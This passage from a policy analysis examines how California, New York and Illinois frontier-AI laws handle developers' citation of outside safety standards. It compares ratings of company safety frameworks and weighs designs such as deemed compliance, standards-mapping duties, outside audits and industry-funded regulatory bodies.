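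### Disclosing pounds and disclosing prose

Congress created the US Toxics Release Inventory in 1986 as a public record in which industrial plants report how much of each listed chemical they release. *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment*, a study of the printed circuit board industry, notes that reported releases have fallen nationwide since reporting began in 1987. The raw totals understate the fall because the government later added industries and chemicals to the inventory.

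Disclosure probably deserves only part of the credit, since Congress and the states also passed the pollution prevention laws during this period. But the inventory gave neighbors, reporters and investors figures they could compare between plants and from year to year.

Disclosure is less reliable when companies choose what to reveal. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) used figures from the inventory because Kim and Lyon had found that companies were strategic about what they reported when they voluntarily disclosed greenhouse gas cuts to the US government. The cuts they claimed "may be no more than greenwash."

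The standards clause falls between these cases. Disclosure is mandatory, but each developer chooses which standards to discuss and how much to reveal. A reader can compare a plant that released 4,000 pounds of a chemical with one that released 9,000, but can't tell whether a developer that is "informed by" ISO/IEC 42001 does more or less than one that "references" it. The inventory's record is therefore weak support for the clause in its present form, but a good argument for making developers' descriptions more comparable.

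### How outsiders rate the frameworks

The most detailed rating of developers' frameworks comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion asks whether the company has defined the maximum risk it will accept in each area. A company receives 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% for a partial answer with little detail, and 100% for an exemplary one. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will."

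The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap was widest in risk governance, where the imaginary company would score 75% and the median score was 20%. In risk analysis, the figures were 39% and 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt mature governance practices from other industries, while some necessary risk analysis methods may not exist yet. Existing standards are also stronger on governance than on risk analysis, so the clause could do the most good in governance, where a developer could adopt a standard immediately.

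Internal audit is a useful test of whether companies follow the standards they cite. ISO/IEC 42001 requires it, but seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on it, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Because OpenAI's later SB 53 framework cites ISO 42001, an investigator could begin by asking whether the company now audits its risk management internally.

Even outside review can leave the main risk unexamined. Anthropic's policy at the time provided for a third-party review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has much the same limitation.

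Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, though it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The scoring also involved judgment, and SaferAI had helped write one of the frameworks it rated, that of the Emirati company G42.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) instead averages letter grades from a panel of seven experts. Institute staff collect evidence on nine companies and 37 indicators, and the experts decide how much weight to give each indicator when they grade the companies in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. The table compares the results for the five companies whose frameworks appear in both ratings.

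| Company | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks | Documents on the institute's grading sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2; Frontier Compliance Framework |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | Preparedness Framework, version 2 |
| Meta | 21% | C- | Frontier AI Framework 1.1; Advanced AI Scaling Framework |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
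| xAI | 16% | D | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 |

Both ratings have the same top two companies and place xAI below the other four. They rank Meta and Google DeepMind in a different order, but the gap between those two companies is small in both ratings. Neither rating suggests that any company's framework is close to good practice in older high-risk industries.

However, the ratings provide little evidence about the standards clause itself. Stelling and colleagues rated Anthropic's voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive than the company's compliance framework. For OpenAI and xAI, the institute's grading sheet lists older documents instead of the ones the companies wrote for SB 53. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, five months after xAI published its SB 53 framework but less than a week after OpenAI published its own. The ratings are best read as a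 baseline for how thin the frameworks were before the clause could have had much effect.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), reviewers found that companies' practices fell below emerging standards such as the EU Code, and that there was a persistent gap between published frameworks and practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the frameworks don't fully align with international risk management standards.

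Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores SB 53 itself, rather than the companies, against ten principles. It finds only partial or vague alignment, because the law provides "disclosure of intent" without verified compliance. That description is fair, but the legislature set out to require disclosure and would probably not regard the lack of verification as a failure.

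Scoring the SB 53 frameworks on the same 65 criteria would test the box-ticking charge directly. If governance scores rose in the areas the cited standards cover, the citations might be having some effect, although the EU Code could also explain the change. If companies cited more standards but their scores stayed the same, the charge would look much stronger.

### What a thin citation can still do

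A published statement lets outsiders see when a company changes its commitments. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework and found that the company had replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function." xAI committed in February 2025 to having outside experts test its safeguards but had dropped that commitment by August. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers used the same kind of comparison to identify four companies that had weakened their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated the finding as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

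These comparisons worked because the earlier versions were specific. With a vague citation, readers would notice a change only if the company removed the standard's name. That is still more than they could learn from Meta's references to unnamed standards.

A thin citation can also help people inside the company. Suppose a security engineer at Northlake knows that the company has cited SP 800-171 but never assessed itself against it. Because of the citation, the engineer can point to a public statement and a list of requirements instead of complaining only that security seems weak. The engineer can ask a manager how many of the requirements Northlake meets, or take the question to the Attorney General. An investigator could use the same list to decide which records to subpoena.

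*Laurie Edelman Scholarship and Mentorship in Action* recounts that Edelman ended her book by challenging plaintiffs' lawyers, who she thought were best placed to stop judges from inferring compliance from ineffective policies. Lawyers can contest that inference more easily when a company has named a standard with requirements, because the court can compare the company's conduct with them, but this is much harder when the company has named the AI RMF.

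The least certain benefit is pressure to improve the standards. If every developer cites the AI RMF and none can cite a threshold from it, the missing thresholds become obvious to NIST and the companies. But NIST and OpenAI already seem to know about them, and there is no evidence that SB 53 led NIST to start drafting guidance on dangerous capabilities.

A citation could matter more if lawmakers later require outside verification. Many of the verification bills rely on existing federal, state and international guidance in place of the missing standards. A document that most developers already claim to use would be an obvious choice for verifiers, and a developer that had cited it for years would find it awkward to argue that it didn't apply.

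## Legal designs that would give standards more force

Under the standards clause, a developer picks the standards, decides how closely to follow them and writes its own account of the result. Lawmakers could take some of those decisions away from the developer in at least five ways. To see how they differ, suppose Northlake, the fictional developer, writes, "Our protection of model weights aligns with SP 800-171."

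| Design | What would happen to Northlake's sentence |
|---|---|
| Deemed compliance | If the state had approved SP 800-171, meeting it would count as meeting the state's own duty on securing weights |
| Explain-or-map duty | Northlake would have to show which of the 97 requirements in Revision 3 it meets and justify the gaps |
| Outside audit | An auditor would check whether the sentence is true |
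| Public standard-setting | A federal agency would decide how well Northlake must protect its weights |
| Industry-backed body | An organization funded by developers would decide, perhaps under federal supervision |

Lawmakers can combine these designs, and Illinois has already combined outside audits with a form of deemed compliance.

### Deemed compliance

Deemed compliance would reward companies for following a demanding standard, which California and New York don't do. A company that met an approved set of outside requirements would not have to show separately that it met the state's. The EU's presumption of conformity works in much the same way.

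On 11 August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), urged Governor Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* to treat developers as compliant with state law once they signed a framework like the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane argued that this would avoid duplicate and inconsistent rules. Federal agencies can also run tests that require sensitive information and national security expertise, which states lack.

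The argument about expertise is a good reason to use federal test results, but not to treat a company that has agreed to be tested as if it had passed. Signing the Code also doesn't show that a company follows it. OpenAI would have qualified almost immediately, because it was already working with CAISI and had announced a week earlier that it would sign the Code. Of the five companies that Brookings names as subject to SB 53, all but Meta have since signed the Code and agreed to federal testing, so California's law would have had little effect.

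Both states adopted a much narrower version, which covers incident reporting but not frameworks. A state office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose reporting rules are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document counts as compliant only to the extent that it meets those rules. The EU Code can't qualify because it isn't federal.

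New York also requires a developer using this route to send the state a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal authorities. California has no such requirement, so it might not learn of an incident directly from the developer.

The standards clause entered SB 53 twenty-five days after Lehane's letter. There is no evidence that the letter prompted it, though the clause acknowledges documents like the Code without giving them legal effect.

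One Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, came closer to OpenAI's proposal. It offered developers protection from liability for mass deaths or billion-dollar damage, unless they had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer with a suitable safety protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU requirements adopted under Article 56, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The bill does not appear to have become law.

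Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which contains the same standards clause as California's law. Under its version of deemed compliance, a developer that follows a qualifying federal document is treated as complying with the whole act, including that clause. To qualify, the document must match the act's requirements on incident reporting, catastrophic risk management and independent audits, and no current federal law appears to match all three. If Congress passed such a law, a developer that followed it might no longer need to describe its use of standards to Illinois.

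The main weakness of deemed compliance is that someone has to judge whether two sets of rules are equivalent. This is fairly easy for incident reports, because a 72-hour deadline is stricter than a 15-day one. It is much harder for frameworks, since signatories to the EU Code choose their own capability tiers and show most of their reasoning only to the AI Office. A state that accepted the Code in place of a framework would also need to keep its own publication rule, or the public would lose information.

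### Explain-or-map duties

A law could leave the choice of standards to the developer but require a much better account of that choice. The developer would list the standards it considered, map their provisions to its practices and justify any departures. Part of Northlake's account might look like this:

| Provision | Northlake's practice | Departure and reason |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023, clause 9.2 (internal audit) | Internal auditors review how we manage frontier risks every October | None |
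| AI RMF 1.0, Measure 1.3 (independent assessment) | Staff who did not build the model repeat the main tests | No outside testers for nuclear risks, because we have not found any with the necessary clearances |
| SP 800-171, Revision 3 | We meet 91 of the 97 requirements for systems that store model weights | We will meet the other six by June; we have withheld the list for security reasons |

Northlake could still reject a standard, but it would have to give a reason that outsiders could criticize. OpenAI would have to identify what it took from ISO/IEC 42001, and Meta would have to name the standards it says it integrates. If every developer used the same format, readers could also compare developers. Illinois took a small step in this direction by requiring developers to publish risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format, but the requirement doesn't cover frameworks.

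No state appears to have proposed requiring frontier developers to map their frameworks fully to standards. The California and New York legislatures' call for standardized disclosure supports such a requirement. Developers could reasonably object that a mapping would help attackers, increase developers' legal exposure and raise copyright problems with ISO standards.

A more basic weakness is that a developer could choose an easy standard and map it perfectly. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing a short list of documents that every developer must address but need not adopt. Northlake could then decline to follow the EU Code's rule on outside testing, but it would still have to address the subject.

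### Whether New York could require this by rule

New York may be able to give standards more force through a rule, without a new statute. A large frontier developer must already describe "in detail" how it handles incorporating standards, and section 1429 authorizes an office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt rules to implement the act "as needed." A rule could define "in detail" to require that the developer identify the document, its edition, the relevant provisions, the developer's practices that match them and any departures.

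Under the same section, the office "may consider" additional reporting or publication requirements that would facilitate safety and transparency. The legislature's examples include providing information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols," and sending frameworks to the office. They don't include mapping, but the legislature expressly made the list non-exhaustive.

A developer challenging a mapping rule could argue that "may consider" gives an agency less authority than "may adopt." This argument doesn't seem very persuasive, because an agency doesn't need statutory permission to consider something. The agency's general power to implement the act would probably support most of the rule anyway.

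Neither power seems to let the office make a standard compulsory. A rule requiring Northlake to meet SP 800-171 would create a new safety duty, whereas the act requires Northlake only to describe how it handles standards. The office could probably ask Northlake why it hadn't met the standard, but not order it to comply.

As a simpler first step, the office could ask large frontier developers which standards they use and in which editions. It could arguably add this question to the disclosure statement that developers must file with it and renew every two years, because the act requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office" in addition to listed items such as owners and contacts. Developers pay the office's costs through an assessment, so reviewing the answers would not depend on general tax revenue.

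Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority broad. The law firm notes that the department has been a leader in regulating cybersecurity for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI.

The department's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) has opened registration ahead of the 1 January 2027 deadline, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November. So far, the department does not appear to have proposed any rule on the standards clause or on how detailed a framework must be.

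A New York rule could also help other states. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using an existing financial-regulatory platform to share confidential AI safety reports securely. The platform could also carry parts of a mapping that are too sensitive to publish. But the act's sharing provision mentions only incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use, so the office might first need to establish its authority to share anything else.

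### Outside audits in Illinois

Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The law, SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and have it audited begin a year later.

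Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill before it passed, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). Other technology interests lobbied hard against it, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar audit duty in its first version of the RAISE Act, but the duty was removed during negotiations that NYU Stern says the industry heavily influenced.

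The auditor checks the developer against the law's section on frameworks, which includes the ten items, the duty to comply with the framework and the ban on false statements. For the standards clause, the auditor would therefore check whether Northlake has described its approach to incorporating standards, whether it follows that approach, and whether its claims are accurate. The auditor would not have to assess whether Northlake chose good standards.

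The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." These govern how to conduct an audit, such as how to gather evidence, but don't limit how dangerous a model may be.

The audit is fairly demanding in other respects. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of anything it published under the act. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result, although it chooses the auditor. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

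In Illinois, the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, while an ISO/IEC 42001 audit normally gives the public only a certificate. Northlake will probably have one framework for California, New York and Illinois. If an Illinois auditor found that Northlake had missed its promised rehearsals, California's Attorney General could read the finding online and use it as a lead in an SB 53 case.

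Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works as intended. That description fits specific commitments, but an auditor would have little to test in a claim that SP 800-171 "informed" Northlake's security.

Audits and an explain-or-map duty would each be considerably weaker without the other. Audits alone could make vague wording more attractive, because a company that makes a specific promise risks a published finding that it broke the promise. An explain-or-map duty would counter this by requiring a specific account, and the audit would test whether that account was true.

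The required assessment of internal controls might also lead auditors to apply standards. An auditor needs criteria for judging whether controls are adequate, and ISO/IEC 42001 would be an obvious choice even if the developer had never cited it. However, SB 315 does not require auditors to use it, and two auditors could use different criteria.

### Federal standards

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to set standards for frontier AI and hold companies to them. An agency could then impose specific limits, which the standards clause can't do. If it set a limit of 20% on a particular virology test, Northlake could not follow a competitor in choosing 30%.

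Part of this idea has support in both parties. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for expert-led federal oversight of safety testing and standards, based on consistent performance benchmarks, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). They also asked Congress to preserve the states' ability to oversee the industry.

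The Trump administration has urged Congress to override state AI laws that conflict with its policy. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported that a bipartisan House draft met strong criticism from key members of both parties. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. A federal law that set binding standards would replace SB 53's standards clause with a stronger requirement, while one that only blocked state laws would remove the clause without replacing it.

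The federal government has already caused trouble by acting against AI companies without a published standard. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department imposed export controls after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, forcing the company to disable the model. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. With a published standard, the companies would at least have known in advance what they had to show.

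The main weakness of public standard-setting is a lack of capacity. NIST has much of the necessary expertise but is not a regulator. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, which Congress is unlikely to let a federal agency pay. The president can now also remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so a new administration could change the standards for political reasons. These problems explain much of the interest in industry-funded bodies.

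### The Appia Foundation

The Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, would try to make compliance with existing standards easier to check. OpenAI, one of its founders, expects Appia's specifications to be open and modular and to cover models, infrastructure and applications, so that several companies could reuse the same evidence.

An Appia specification for control A.6.2.4 of ISO/IEC 42001, which covers verification and validation, might list the records an assessor should see, such as those showing which version of the model the developer tested and what tools the model could use. OpenAI has recommended disclosing similar details in third-party evaluations. An auditor in Illinois could use such criteria even though the law doesn't mention them.

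The standards Appia starts from will limit its criteria. Appia can't get a capability threshold from ISO/IEC 42001, although it could also draw on other frameworks. The criteria are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires their use.

### Google's proposed regulatory organization

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposed a body with more power, called a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. The industry would fund it, and a federal agency, such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department, would oversee it. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. It could pay market salaries, and its staff could have the security clearances needed for classified information about weapons.

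FARO would keep a repository of standards and benchmarks for building, testing and deploying advanced models. It could also base rules on industry best practices, Frontier Model Forum guidelines, and ANSI and ISO standards. A developer can cite most of these sources under the standards clause, but FARO would choose among them and enforce the resulting rules.

Google proposes to do this in stages:

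1. Each developer publishes a framework and follows it.
2. Independent auditors check once a year whether the developer has followed its framework.
3. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer attests to FARO that it has followed its framework and applied appropriate standards.
4. Once FARO has adopted substantive benchmarks, auditors may test the models against them.

The first two stages closely resemble the Illinois law, but Illinois requires publication, while Google would have auditors send their final reports to FARO in confidence after the audited company had a chance to address the findings. The public might therefore learn less from FARO's audits than from those in Illinois until the fourth stage, for which Google sets no date.

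Google's list of what a framework should contain includes thresholds, mitigations, security, incident response and governance, but omits the use of outside standards, probably because FARO would eventually supply the standards itself.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called in July for a similar body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a body under the SEC and that the White House was reviewing it, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Hassabis wanted the body operating by the end of the year, but it does not appear to exist yet.

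Developers might write lenient rules for themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* adds that Google is recommending rules and also "helping define what counts as an AI problem." If FARO's standards omitted a risk, companies could comply fully and still ignore it. Industry-consensus best practices under the state laws are circular in the same way, but FARO's standards would have federal approval.

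Thomas thinks careful design can limit this danger. Independent members should outnumber industry members on the board, as they do at FINRA, 12 to 10. The supervising agency should be able to request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response is inadequate, since companies would otherwise tend to write one acceptable set of rules and stop. Thomas would fund the body by charging companies that provide computing power, so that no single developer could threaten its budget.

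Thomas points out that enforcement is the least developed part of these proposals. They mostly don't explain who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer disputed a finding. Congress would have to make membership compulsory and the rules binding. In the meantime, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary version. Thomas also suggests that federal agencies buy AI only from companies that follow the standards this version approves, much as some government contracts already require compliance with SP 800-171.
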